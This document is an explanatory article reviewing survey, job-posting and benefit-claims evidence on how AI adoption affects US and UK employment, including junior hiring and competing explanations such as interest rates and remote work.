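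The old question had already led to one misleading story. In September 2025, the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart titled "AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies", which showed the rate for firms with 250 or more employees falling from around 14% to 12% over the summer. Only about 440 of the 20,000 replies in a typical round come from such firms, so their figures are noisy. Under the new wording, Willison's averages for these firms rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 41% in October, so large companies were not giving up on AI, though the old measure might have kept falling.

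The switch to "Super Intelligence" in October 2026 seems to have caused only a small break in the Census figures. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a tabulation of those figures by the consultancy Kent Applied, puts the national rate at 24.6% in the last survey with the old name and at 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two. The rate had been rising by about half a point per survey, so 25.0% is roughly half a point below trend. The share answering "do not know" reached 13.9%, but nobody has established a link to the new name, according to International Business Times UK. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the executive order behind the change covers every federal department and agency, so other government surveys may change their wording too.

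### Did firms do what they planned?

At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms in the BTOS expected to be using AI within six months, and by the end of June the adoption rate had reached that level.

The next test uses the Bureau's AI supplement, a set of extra questions asked between November 2025 and February 2026. Adoption was then 18%, and Bonney and colleagues reported that firms' answers implied 22% within six months. When each of the six surveys in Kent Applied's table is matched with the one 26 weeks later, the average rate rises from 17.9% to 21.1%, so about 3.3 points of the expected 4-point rise happened on time. Adoption passed 22% in the survey ending 9 August, two weeks after the last of the matched surveys. The comparison is slightly unfair to the firms, because they were predicting use at any time in the next six months, while the adoption rate covers only two weeks.

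Firms' later plans underestimated how many would use AI. The highest expected rate that the Census Bureau reported for the months up to May 2026 was 23%, but 24.6% of firms were using AI in the survey ending 4 October, half a year after one that closed in early April and before the change of name.

Firms' plans have predicted adoption six months ahead to within a couple of points. This is useful, but adoption was rising steadily, so any sensible forecast would have done fairly well. The totals could also match by luck if firms that dropped their plans were offset by others that adopted AI without planning to. The Census Bureau could check this by comparing each firm's plans with its later answers, because each firm answers up to five times in a year. Executives' forecasts of AI's effect on headcount may be less accurate, because a firm has much less control over that effect than over whether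 it uses AI.

### How much work AI is involved in

Adoption rates count light and heavy users alike, so the RPS also asks people who used generative AI for their job in the previous week how many workdays they used it. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, Bick, Blandin and Deming use the answers to estimate the share of all work hours that involve AI, counting non-users as zero. The share rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026, according to FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* The later share equals about two and a half hours of a 40-hour week, averaged over all workers, which limits the size of the effect to expect in national employment figures.

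The same people estimate how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without AI, choosing from brackets that run from less than one hour to more than four. In the economists' series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, the time saved rose from 1.4% of all work hours in the last quarter of 2024 to 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026. In a 40-hour week, 2.2% is 52 minutes averaged over all workers, or a little over two hours for each of the 39% who had used AI in the previous week. This implies that each hour of work with AI saves about 20 minutes.

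These savings are rough estimates because nobody times the same task with and without AI, so respondents have to guess how long the work would have taken without it. The top bracket is also open-ended. In the November 2024 survey, 20.5% of those who had used AI in the previous week reported saving four hours or more, according to ITIF's *Frequent Generative AI Users Report Saving Hours Weekly at Work* (2025). The estimate therefore depends partly on how many hours the economists assign to that bracket.

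Lazer and colleagues surveyed 38,375 adults and found that the 9% of workers who reported saving at least eight hours a week accounted for more than half of all the hours reported saved. Another 24% reported saving between one and eight hours. Even if everyone in both groups saved only the minimum, the average would be 58 minutes per worker, already more than the 52 minutes from the RPS. If the heaviest users exaggerate, or forget the time they spend checking AI's mistakes, the total could be far too high.

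Estimates for single occupations would be the most useful for spotting disruption, but they are very noisy. Bick and colleagues put the share of hours involving AI among life, physical and social scientists at 3.2% in the third quarter of 2025, 12.7% in the first quarter of 2026 and 10.1% in the second. The fourfold rise in six months and the drop that followed look more like the effect of a small sample than of real changes in use, though scientists may have taken up AI quickly.

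It is also unclear whether use at work is still getting heavier. *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* (Edelman, 2026) reports that the share of adults using AI at least six days a week, for any purpose, rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. But Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which publishes the RPS results, puts AI use at only 5.3% of work hours in August and time saved at 2.1%. These figures may not be comparable with the quarterly series, so they are weak evidence of a fall, but they don't show a surge at work either.

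Saving time also doesn't always increase output. Someone who finishes a report an hour early may start the next one, check the figures more carefully or take a longer break, but only starting the next report clearly increases what the firm produces.

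## Do employers' and workers' expectations about AI and jobs match what happens?

Workers who use AI estimate that it saves them a couple of hours a week, but their employers decide whether to use that time to increase output, improve the work or cut jobs. Several central banks have therefore asked executives how AI has affected their headcount and what they expect next. Most executives report no effect so far, but many expect small cuts. The few layoff forecasts old enough to check were too high. Workers rate their own risk of losing a job to AI far higher than anything employers predict.

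### Nearly 6,000 executives in four countries

Yotzov and colleagues asked executives in four existing panels the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. About 1,000 answers came from the US Survey of Business Uncertainty and about 2,500 from the German central bank's panel. Macquarie University's panel supplied answers from 602 Australian firms, and the rest came from the Bank of England's Decision Maker Panel. Staff on the US and UK panels telephone each firm to confirm the executive's position before inviting them, and they don't pay participants. These precautions matter because impostors can make up much of the sample in paid online surveys of senior managers.

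The economists asked executives how AI had affected the number of employees in their business over the past three years, and how they expected it to do so over the next three. The five possible answers ranged from a cut of more than 5% to a rise of more than 5%. To calculate an average, the economists counted a large change as 7.5%, a small one as 2.5% and "no impact" as zero.

More than 90% of firms reported that AI had not affected jobs so far, and 89% reported no effect on productivity, which the survey defined as sales per employee. The average effect on jobs was close to zero, and productivity rose by an average of 0.29%. The same executives expected AI to cut jobs by 0.7% and raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. They forecast larger changes in the United States (a 1.2% cut in jobs and a 2.3% gain in productivity) and the United Kingdom (a 1.4% cut and a 1.9% gain).

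The forecast cut comes from a minority of firms, since 63% expected no impact on jobs. Another 18% expected a small cut, which subtracts 0.45 percentage points from the average, and 8% expected a large one, which subtracts 0.6. Firms that expected AI to add jobs add back about 0.35. The forecast is therefore sensitive to the assumption that large cuts average 7.5%. If they averaged 15%, the overall forecast would be a cut of about 1.3%, nearly twice as big.

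The four-country average also weights each survey by its number of replies, so Germany counts more than twice as much as the United States. The economists convert the 0.7% into about 1.75 million fewer jobs by 2028. But the US forecast alone implies a loss of 1.6 million of the country's roughly 135 million private-sector jobs, and the UK forecast would add several hundred thousand to that loss. Weighting by number of workers would give a total of about 2 million.

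These executives' forecasts of total headcount a year ahead have been informative but far from exact. In one of the panels, firms that forecast 10 percentage points more job growth than others went on to grow by only about 4.7 points more. AI's share of the change in headcount over three years is harder to predict, and such predictions are harder to check.

### How a firm can hire fewer beginners and report no effect

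Suppose a consultancy has 400 staff and usually hires 20 graduates a year to replace people who leave. AI now does much of the drafting that graduates used to do, so this year the firm hires 10 graduates and 10 experienced consultants. Because it still has 400 staff, an executive can accurately report that AI has had no effect on the number of employees, even though the firm has halved its graduate hiring.

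A growing firm can give the same answer for another reason. Suppose the consultancy had planned to expand to 420 employees, but AI lets it handle the extra work with 400. Its headcount has not fallen since last year, but it is almost 5% below what it would have been. The executive's answer depends on which comparison comes to mind. A Texas wholesaler described this strategy in the Dallas Fed's *Special Questions* (2026). It wants to raise productivity so that it can grow without adding staff as quickly, and it does not see AI as a replacement for staff.

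The survey can also miss small effects because firms round them to zero. A 400-person firm that employs two fewer people because of AI will probably tick "no impact". If every private employer in the United States had 0.5% fewer jobs because of AI and answered the same way, the average reported effect would be zero, even though about 675,000 jobs were missing.

Executives who expect AI to cut jobs mostly expect the cuts to come from reduced hiring. Yotzov and colleagues asked some of the British firms that forecast a reduction how it would happen, and the firms expected about two-thirds of it to come from fewer new hires rather than more departures.

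### What panels of existing firms leave out

Yotzov and colleagues acknowledge that their survey cannot cover firms that do not exist yet, which may use AI to create jobs. The survey also misses firms that have closed. If AI puts a translation agency out of business, its executive is no longer on the panel to report the lost jobs.

Jobs can also disappear at a supplier. One Texas wholesaler told the Dallas Fed that it was using AI for one-off projects it might normally hire outside professionals to do. The wholesaler can correctly report no effect on its own staff, while the professionals who lost the work may blame a slow market. Similarly, a company that uses AI to win customers might report that AI helped it grow, while its shrinking rival reports only weak sales. Adding up their answers would count the jobs gained but miss the ones lost.

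### Past and expected effects in the Federal Reserve's surveys

The regional Federal Reserve banks ask similar questions of smaller groups of firms. The most useful surveys ask the same respondents about the past and the future. In May 2026 the Dallas Fed surveyed 313 Texas executives, about two-thirds of whom said their firms used AI. Of those firms, 10% said AI had reduced their need for workers and 1% said it had increased it. Over the next few years, 29% expected AI to reduce their need for workers and 4% expected it to increase it. Among firms that did not yet use AI but planned to, only 13% expected to need fewer workers.

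Firms that use AI seem to have become less confident that their staffing will stay the same. According to the Dallas Fed (2025), 64% of firms using generative AI in May 2025 expected no effect on their need for workers, compared with 38% of AI users a year later. But another 20% in 2026 expected AI to change the type of workers they need but not the number. If the 2025 figure includes firms like these, most of the drop disappears.

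The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) covers firms in Arkansas and parts of six neighbouring states. In May, 49% expected no noticeable effect on staffing in the next 12 months, 18% expected a change in skills rather than headcount, and nearly 20% expected slight reductions. One accounting firm had raised its capacity by 30% to 40% with AI and had less need for a planned expansion. A survey question about headcount can miss this kind of loss. TechInformed notes that the bank does not disclose how many firms answered, so it is hard to tell how precise the percentages are.

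*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports national figures from the CFO Survey, which Duke University runs with the Richmond and Atlanta Feds. In the survey, 734 financial executives estimated AI's effect on their firms in 2025 and forecast it for 2026. Firms with at least 500 workers and smaller firms both reported almost no change in employment for 2025. For 2026, the larger firms forecast a 0.7% cut and the smaller firms a 0.08% rise. Weighted to represent the whole economy, the forecasts imply about 502,000 fewer jobs in 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of 262,000 to 741,000. That is less than 0.4% of employment in one year, which fits the 1.2% cut over three years that US executives forecast in a survey by Yotzov and colleagues.

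The CFO Survey also shows that a headcount figure can hide changes in the work. Executives forecast only a tiny change in total jobs, but 44% described at least some replacement when asked which roles AI would replace. They expected routine clerical workers' share of staff to fall by more than two percentage points by 2028, partly offset by a rise in skilled technical roles.

Executives' estimates of AI's effect on productivity depend heavily on how economists ask. In *How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), firms reported that AI had raised output per worker by 1.8% in 2025. When the economists calculated the gain from the same firms' answers about revenue and employment, they got about 0.6%. They suggest that revenue lags behind real improvements, but executives may also overrate AI's effect on things they do not measure. Both figures are well above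 the 0.29% gain over three years in the four-country study.

Surveys of the industries most exposed to AI can show much worse results. Pound Sterling Live's *Bank of England Faces Mounting AI-induced Labour Shock* describes a Morgan Stanley survey of firms in banking, software, technology hardware, semiconductors and professional services. The firms reported that over 12 months they eliminated 12% of roles, left 15% unfilled and added 22% through new hires, for a net job loss of 5%. This figure is weak evidence about the whole economy, but an economy-wide average near zero would also hide a loss confined to a few industries.

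### How earlier forecasts turned out

The New York Fed has asked firms in and around New York City about AI every August since 2024, so their expectations can be compared with what they later reported. The figures below come from its reports *Are Businesses Scaling Back Hiring Due to AI?* (2025) and *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026), except for the last row, which comes from *Firms and Artificial Intelligence* (Kosakow and Waddell, 2026) and uses the Richmond Fed's surveys.

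| Forecast | Date of forecast | Share expecting it | Date of later answer | Share reporting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layoffs because of AI, New York service firms | August 2024 | About 13% | August 2025 | 1% |
| Layoffs because of AI, New York service firms | August 2025 | 13% | August 2026 | 4% |
| Fewer hires because of AI, New York service firms | August 2025 | Nearly 25% | August 2026 | 15% |
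| Using AI to automate tasks, Richmond Fed region | June 2024 | 45% | December 2025 | 56% (using AI in operations) |

Firms in the New York region substantially overpredicted layoffs twice. They also overpredicted hiring cuts, but by less. Firms in the Richmond region slightly underpredicted their use of AI. This pattern would make sense if managers can decide to buy software but do not yet know how many fewer workers they will need.

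The New York comparison is imperfect because the periods do not match. The August 2025 forecast covered the following six months, but the August 2026 answers covered the six months before that survey, so they would not include any layoffs in late 2025. The group of firms using AI also changed from year to year.

These percentages count only firms that use AI, so they hide some of the growth in AI's effects as more firms adopt it. Among New York service firms, AI use rose from 40% in 2025 to 61% in 2026. The share of AI users that hired fewer people rose only from 12% to 15%, but the share of all service firms that did so rose from about 5% to 9%. The share of all service firms that laid off workers rose from 0.4% to 2.4%. The share that hired more people because of AI also rose, from about 4% to 8%, so the number of firms doesn't show whether jobs rose or fell overall.

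Kosakow and Waddell also compared AI users with other firms in the December 2025 survey, a comparison that does not require managers to judge AI's effect. The users were no more likely to report lower employment in the past month or to expect it in the next six months. This is evidence against large immediate cuts, but firms that adopt AI may already have been growing faster, which would hide a modest loss.

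The three-year forecasts from Yotzov and colleagues run to the end of 2028, so it is too early to judge them. But UK executives have already raised their estimate of the share of jobs AI will cut over three years, from 0.8% in early 2025 to 1.4% by the following winter.

### Employees expect more jobs, yet many fear losing their own

Yotzov and colleagues also put their questions to about 3,000 US workers in December 2025. On average, employees expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5% over three years, while US executives expected AI to reduce it by 1.2%. Executives are probably better informed, since they set hiring budgets and most employees see only their own team. The employee figures also exclude contractors, the self-employed and anyone without a job, so people AI had already displaced had little chance of being counted.

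Workers give much more pessimistic answers when asked about their own jobs. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) asked US workers how likely they were to lose their job to generative AI within two years for *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, a National Bureau of Economic Research conference paper. The average answer was 20%, with 25% among those who use AI at work and 18% among those who do not.

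A few high answers raise these averages. Over half of non-users and 40% of users put the risk below 5%, while one user in ten put it above 50%. The economists asked all respondents this question only in March 2026. Before that, they asked only AI users.

Workers' average estimate of a 20% chance of losing their job to AI within two years is implausibly high if it is a forecast. It works out to about 10.6% a year. Hartley and colleagues cite a 2024 New York Fed survey in which workers put their risk of losing a job for any reason over the next year at 13%, close to the 16% who did. If both averages were right, AI would account for about four-fifths of all the job loss workers expect.

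The two worker surveys do not strictly contradict each other, because a firm can lay off some people and hire more, and an employee of a growing firm may still expect to be replaced. But the size of the difference suggests that the answers depend heavily on whether the question is about the firm or the respondent. Fear of layoffs can affect the economy even when it is mistaken, because people who expect to lose their jobs tend to cut their spending in advance.

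### Have workers' fears come true?

Hartley and colleagues compared these fears with records of job advertisements and layoffs. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how outcomes changed after an event in groups that the event should affect to different degrees. Here the event is ChatGPT's release, and the groups are about 85 occupations with different exposure scores from Eloundou and colleagues:

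outcome = occupation's usual level + change common to all occupations that month + β × exposure × after

"After" is 0 until the end of November 2022 and 1 from then on, so β measures how much more the outcome changed in exposed occupations. The method works only if all the occupations would have followed the same path without ChatGPT. To make the results easier to interpret, the economists converted exposure into the rate of AI use it predicts. A 10-point difference in predicted use corresponds to about 30 points of exposure.

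They measured postings with data from Lightcast, which collects online job advertisements, and layoffs with the CPS, the monthly household survey, by following people from one month to the next. Occupations with predicted use 10 points higher had 2.7% fewer postings (standard error 2.7 points), and the share of their workers who moved from a job into unemployment each month was 0.14 percentage points higher (standard error 0.12). Neither result is statistically distinguishable from zero, and the effect on people leaving the labour force was smaller.

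These results rule out a catastrophe but not substantial harm. The confidence interval for the effect on layoffs extends to an increase of about 0.37 percentage points a month, compared with a typical rate of around 1.1%. If the true effect were that large and lasted two years, roughly nine more workers in every hundred would have moved into unemployment. The CPS measure also misses people whom firms never hired.

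One test did find a statistically significant effect. When Hartley and colleagues replaced their exposure scores with Anthropic's measure, which draws on actual use of Claude, they found that postings fell by 11% for every 10 points of predicted use. They give this result little weight because struggling firms may push their staff to use AI, which would make the decline a cause of AI use. That concern is legitimate, but a measure of real use may also be better at identifying the jobs that employers are changing. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

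The paper's conclusion that workers' fears "are not borne out" is premature. The postings data end in February 2025 and the layoff data in late 2025, but workers surveyed in March 2026 were predicting what would happen by March 2028. The paper shows that AI had not caused mass layoffs before the survey, and its authors accept that they cannot tell whether workers' fears are mistaken or have not yet come true.

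### Does using AI cause the fear?

Hartley and colleagues think workers become afraid when they see what AI tools can do. Among AI users, each extra ten hours of use a week was associated with a 3.2-point higher estimate of the chance of job loss, even after accounting for background and broad occupation. The more fearful half were also more likely to use AI for programming (17% against 13%) and technology design (19% against 13%). The less fearful half used it more for writing (49% against 34%). The economists infer that people who watch AI do the core of their job feel replaceable, while people who use it to draft text feel helped by it.

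This fits the Dallas Fed's finding that firms already using AI expect more job cuts than firms about to adopt it. But causation could run the other way, if anxious workers use AI more to keep up, or if employers who plan to cut jobs push their staff to use it.

Careless answers could also partly explain the task figures. Respondents who tick boxes at random and give middling probabilities would make rare tasks look more common among fearful workers and common tasks look less common. The survey found roughly this pattern. Fearful workers were also more likely to report using AI for equipment maintenance, which is hard to explain as a response to seeing AI do office work. The survey included attention checks, which should reduce the problem.

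### Can workers' fears predict which occupations lose jobs?

None of these surveys has shown that workers can foresee their own layoffs better than a statistician could. Workers in more exposed occupations report higher risks, 21% on average compared with 16% in less exposed ones, but this shows only that their fears agree with the exposure scores, which might be poor predictors of job loss. The New York Fed comparison of 13% expected and 16% actual job loss is encouraging about workers' judgement in general, but it combines all causes and occupations, so it does not show whether programmers or clerks can foresee their own layoffs.

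A proper test would record the average fear in each occupation, wait two years, and check whether the occupations with the most fearful workers lost more jobs than their exposure scores and previous trends predicted. The existing survey is probably too small for this. It averages about 4,200 respondents a wave, or around 45 in each of 94 occupation groups. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, each group's average would have a standard error of nearly 4 points, almost as large as the 5-point gap between more and less exposed workers. Pooling several waves would make the averages more precise, but it would also blur recent changes, which matter most for an early warning.

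## Do job postings fall before jobs do?

Employers usually advertise a job weeks before anyone starts it, so a cut in hiring should reduce postings before it reduces payrolls. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, found that advertisements for the US occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022. Payroll records show young workers' employment in those occupations starting to fall behind about seven months later. But OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until 30 November 2022, so something else almost certainly started the fall in postings.

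### How companies turn advertisements into data

Most of the studies below use data from Lightcast, which scrapes more than 220,000 websites a day. Its software removes duplicates, assigns each posting an occupation and an industry, and extracts details such as the experience required. Iscenko and Curto Millet used 238 million of its US postings, from September 2019 to August 2025. The job site Indeed publishes a daily index of the postings on its own site. LinkUp collects postings only from employers' career pages, which avoids most of the copies found on job boards but misses firms without a career page. State of AI's *AI and Labor Market Demand* describes a University of Maryland project that used 155 million LinkUp postings from 2018 to 2025.

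The software can only estimate much of this. If an employer posts the same job on three boards under slightly different titles, the software may count it three times. Lightcast also infers whether a job is junior from its title and description. Many advertisements don't state how much experience they require, which doesn't always mean they require none. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) adjust for this by giving more weight to complete advertisements that resemble the incomplete ones.

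A constant error does little to distort a trend, but the methods for counting job advertisements change. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) stopped publishing its count of live advertisements in July 2025 and now counts only new ones. The two counts can move differently because the live count also depends on how long advertisements stay up. If employers post 1,000 advertisements a day and each stays up for 20 days, 20,000 are live at any time. If each stays up for 30 days, the live count rises to 30,000, although employers still post 1,000 a day.

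### Why a posting is not a vacancy

The official US measure of job openings is the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), in which the Bureau of Labor Statistics asks about 21,000 workplaces how many jobs they had open on the last business day of the month. An opening counts only if there is work to do, the job could start within 30 days and the employer is recruiting from outside. An employer should therefore leave out jobs it has advertised but isn't trying to fill ("ghost jobs") and include a job it hopes to fill through a referral.

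JOLTS also differs from posting data in that it counts open jobs rather than advertisements. A call centre that needs 40 people may run a single advertisement. If AI lets it hire only 10, it will probably still run one, so JOLTS would record a 75% fall and the posting data would record no change. Posting data could therefore miss a fall in openings in customer service, an occupation exposed to AI in which employers often hire in bulk.

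Recruitment agencies distort the data in the other direction, because they advertise jobs at other companies. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), a study of résumés and job postings, Hosseini and Lichtinger dropped the 1% of firms with the most postings per hire after finding many such agencies among them.

Researchers still prefer postings for studying AI because JOLTS is slower and does not break openings down by occupation, so it cannot separate a bank's openings for programmers from its openings for cashiers. The economist Guy Berger's *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (10/22)*, dated 22 October 2026, already covered Indeed's postings, while the September JOLTS figures were not due until 3 November.

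### When postings fall and jobs do not

Postings are most useful when firms shrink by not replacing people who leave, which layoff notices and benefit claims miss. Iscenko and Curto Millet show how quickly this affects young workers. If an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 and employers hire nobody for a year, the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter because no 22-year-olds are left. Every older group stays the same size because younger workers age into it. A general hiring freeze can therefore look like job losses specific to beginners.

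Fewer postings don't always mean fewer jobs. If 30 of a firm's 100 workers quit each year, it needs 30 replacements. If the job market cools and only 20 quit, it needs 20, so it hires a third fewer people while its headcount stays at 100.

Something similar probably explains a chart that Lodefalk (2026) describes as widely circulated. It shows US share prices rising by more than 70% since November 2022 while job openings fell by more than 30%, with AI as the suspected cause. Total employment grew over the same period. Openings had reached a record in March 2022, when employers were competing for scarce workers, so the chart leaves out the first eight months of the decline.

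### Dating the decline

Three groups of researchers have tried to date when exposed occupations began to weaken. Iscenko and Curto Millet, economists at Google, ranked 767 occupations by the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues. Postings for the most exposed fifth fell sharply from spring 2022 to the end of the year. Junior and senior postings within these occupations fell roughly in parallel, and the junior ones stabilised sooner. Google sells AI products, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but economists at the New York Fed reached a similar one.

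In *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), Audoly, Guerin and Topa compared Lightcast postings for occupations scoring at least 0.2 on Anthropic's 0-to-1 measure of observed exposure with postings for the rest. They measured the gap between the two groups relative to its level in the third quarter of 2022. The gap began to open before 2022, showed no clear extra break after ChatGPT's release and stabilised after 2023. If AI had caused the relative decline in exposed occupations' postings, the two groups should have moved together until the release and then separated. Junior postings did not fall relative to senior ones in the exposed occupations.

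*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) found the same timing without using postings. It combined monthly unemployment insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025 with employment figures to estimate the chance that a worker in each broad occupation and state was claiming benefits. That chance is usually 20% to 80% lower in highly exposed occupations than in unexposed ones. The gap began to narrow in early 2022, and it disappeared in some quarters from 2023 to 2025.

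Benefit records leave out most new graduates, because few have worked long enough to claim, so Frank and colleagues also studied 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. The graduates of 2021 and 2022 were less likely than earlier classes to start in the tenth of jobs most exposed to AI, and this decline began months before ChatGPT was released. They were also under-represented in well-paid jobs, which suggests that the job market was weaker for graduates in general.

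One objection to all three studies is that employers react to what they expect AI to do, so effects could begin before it is widely used. Few employers, though, were expecting a tool like ChatGPT in March 2022. GitHub's Copilot, an AI tool that completes code, became generally available that June, but Frank and colleagues point out that it cannot explain the same early rise in claims among legal and office workers.

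These findings weaken the case that AI started the decline, but AI could still have prolonged it. Postings might have recovered in 2024 without AI, in which case AI would have had an effect even if the gap stayed stable.

### Did interest rates cause the fall?

Postings for exposed occupations peaked in March 2022, the month the Federal Reserve began its fastest series of interest rate rises in four decades. Higher rates make borrowing to expand more expensive, and some industries depend on such borrowing more than others. About 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations are in information, finance, or professional and technical services, compared with under 2% in the least exposed fifth. Iscenko and Curto Millet describe these industries as especially sensitive to the cost of capital. Postings for exposed occupations also fell further than others in early 2020, when generative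 AI could not have been the reason, so these jobs may simply be more sensitive to downturns.

When Frank and colleagues left interest rates out of their model, AI exposure appeared to have a large effect on benefit claims after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. When they let exposed occupations respond to the federal funds rate, the Fed's main policy rate, the effect was no longer statistically significant and added less than 0.001 to the share of variation explained. This is good evidence against the simple before-and-after comparison, but weaker evidence that rates were the true cause, because rates were near zero until March 2022 and high for years after ChatGPT's release. The evidence that separates the two explanations comes mainly from the eight months in between, the milder rate rises of the late 2010s and the recent cuts.

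Two details fit the interest-rate explanation badly. The New York Fed economists found that the gap opened before 2022, when rates had not yet risen. If high rates had caused the gap, it should also have narrowed after the Federal Reserve began cutting them in September 2024, but it only stabilised. The second detail is not decisive, because rates stayed well above their 2021 level.

Frank and colleagues list other causes that began before ChatGPT. Technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. From the 2022 tax year, US firms also had to deduct research costs, including software developers' salaries, over five years instead of all at once, which made developers more expensive to employ in the short term. Nobody has yet produced a peer-reviewed estimate of how many jobs the tax change eliminated.

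### Did firms that adopted AI cut junior hiring?

Hosseini and Lichtinger avoid some of these problems by comparing firms instead of occupations. They combined LinkedIn résumés with 199 million postings for about 281,000 US firms. They searched the postings for terms such as "large language model" and found 603,152 matches. They then used a language model to identify 131,845 of these as advertisements for "GenAI integrators", people whose job would be to introduce or run generative AI at the firm. They count the 10,433 firms that posted at least one such advertisement as adopters. These adopters make up 3.7% of the sample's firms but 16% of its jobs.

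The main estimate is a triple difference:

effect = (junior change − senior change at adopters) − (junior change − senior change at other firms)

Subtracting the change in senior jobs removes the effect of firm-wide changes such as falling sales. The calculation also allows for industry trends that affect juniors and seniors differently. Junior employment at adopters held steady relative to senior employment until the end of 2022, then fell by about 9% within six quarters. In a separate test that tracks each firm before and after its first integrator advertisement, junior employment was flat beforehand and about 8% lower two years later.

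The loss came from hiring. Adopters hired about four fewer juniors per quarter, and slightly fewer juniors left. That is a reduction of roughly 25%, since adopters are much larger than the average firm and hired about 15 juniors a quarter. Hosseini and Lichtinger report 80% because they divide by the average for all firms, about five junior hires a quarter. The 25% reduction also fits the 9% figure better. Four fewer hires and one fewer departure per quarter add up to about 18 missing juniors after six quarters, or 8% of the 226 that an average adopter employed.

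If AI was replacing beginners' work, that work should also disappear from job advertisements for beginners. Hosseini and Lichtinger used a language model to match 355,013 postings from 1,000 firms to standard O*NET tasks, then compared how often each task appeared before and after ChatGPT's release. At firms that adopted AI, the tasks most exposed to it became 15 to 17 percentage points less common in junior advertisements, relative to the least exposed tasks and to other firms. They found no such fall in senior advertisements. The junior result is only marginally significant, but it is more direct evidence of replacement than a fall in the number of postings. Higher interest rates could reduce postings, but they give firms no obvious reason to remove particular tasks from junior jobs.

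The timing of the fall in employment is harder to explain. It began in the first quarter of 2023, but fewer than a fifth of the adopters had posted an integrator job by then. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for roles they expected AI to take over. This is possible, but they cannot test it with their data. Alternatively, firms that would later invest in AI may have differed in some other way. The study does check whether they were more sensitive to interest rates. From 2015 to 2021, adopters' junior employment was no more sensitive than other firms' to unexpected changes in monetary policy, but those changes were much smaller than the interest rate increases of 2022 and 2023.

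Integrator advertisements also identify only some of the firms that use AI. Indeed Hiring Lab found that almost 6% of firms had a posting mentioning AI by the end of 2025, when 18% of firms told the Census Bureau that they used it. If many firms in the comparison group also use AI, the estimated effect would usually be too small.

Total postings at firms that adopted AI also fell relative to other firms from early 2023. Liu and Webber (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firms’ Job-Posting Behavior*, found no such fall when they compared Lightcast postings with AI adoption across industries and firms. They looked only at total postings, so they could have missed a shift from junior to senior jobs, but that does not explain why the two studies disagree about the total.

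### Remote work as a rival explanation

Lambert and Schindler think economists have blamed AI for an effect of remote work. A beginner takes up a senior colleague's time, and the firm accepts this because the beginner learns and becomes more valuable. If working from home makes supervision harder and learning slower, hiring an experienced person becomes more attractive. The jobs that people can do from home are largely the ones that AI can help with. Rankings of 683 occupations on these two measures have a correlation of 0.77.

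Their data cover 243 million new hires and 407 million postings in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Junior workers' share of new hires in 2023–2025 was well below its 2019 level in all four countries, by about 8 to 11 percentage points at the end. To separate the two causes, they estimated:

junior share = usual level + common change + (a × remote exposure + b × AI exposure) × after

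"After" equals 1 from 2023 onward and 0 in the 2017–2019 baseline. The table shows how many percentage points the junior share of hires changed for each standard deviation of exposure, first with one cause in the model and then with both.

| Comparison | Exposure | Alone | With both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations within states or regions | Remote work | −1.69 | −1.42 |
| Occupations within states or regions | AI | −1.34 | −0.41 |
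| Occupation groups within firms | Remote work | −1.88 | −1.57 |
| Occupation groups within firms | AI | −1.59 | −0.45 |

The estimate for remote work barely changes, while the estimate for AI shrinks by about 70%. For the share of postings that ask for at most three years' experience, the AI estimate changes sign. Lambert and Schindler also found that at firms that actually advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022, the junior share later fell 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points more than at firms with a similar mix of occupations. The pattern held when they left out computing jobs, so the technology slump alone does not explain it.

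The test favors remote work over AI because Lambert and Schindler could observe which firms offered remote jobs but had only scores for what AI might do, not records of which firms used it. They simulated random errors in those scores and found that such errors would rarely make an AI effect look like a remote-work effect. The simulation does not cover systematic errors, such as scores that miss what newer models can do. Remote exposure may also stand in for other traits that remote-friendly employers share, such as sensitivity to interest rates.

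The two causes may also be connected. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* argues that the pandemic broke junior office jobs into separate digital tasks, which AI could then take over. If so, a model that holds remote work constant would leave out part of AI's effect.

Researchers also disagree about whether junior postings have fallen at all. The New York Fed economists found no relative decline. They used data from the same company as Lambert and Schindler, but classified jobs by the company's junior and senior labels instead of by years of experience. The LinkUp project put entry-level jobs at 12.6% of all US postings in 2025, the highest share in eight years apart from the post-pandemic surge. That figure covers every occupation, so growth in entry-level postings in shops or hospitals could outweigh a fall in offices. Claims about entry-level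 postings are hard to interpret without knowing how "entry-level" is defined and which occupations are included.

### British advertisements and nine AI raters

British data show how much the answer can depend on the exposure score. In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026) asked nine AI models from three companies to rate how far AI could speed up 44 work activities in each of 25 occupational groups. The models largely agreed on which jobs were more exposed but not on how exposed they were. The share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from less than 0.1% with one model to 38% with another. Henseke and colleagues therefore ranked the occupations and repeated every calculation nine times.

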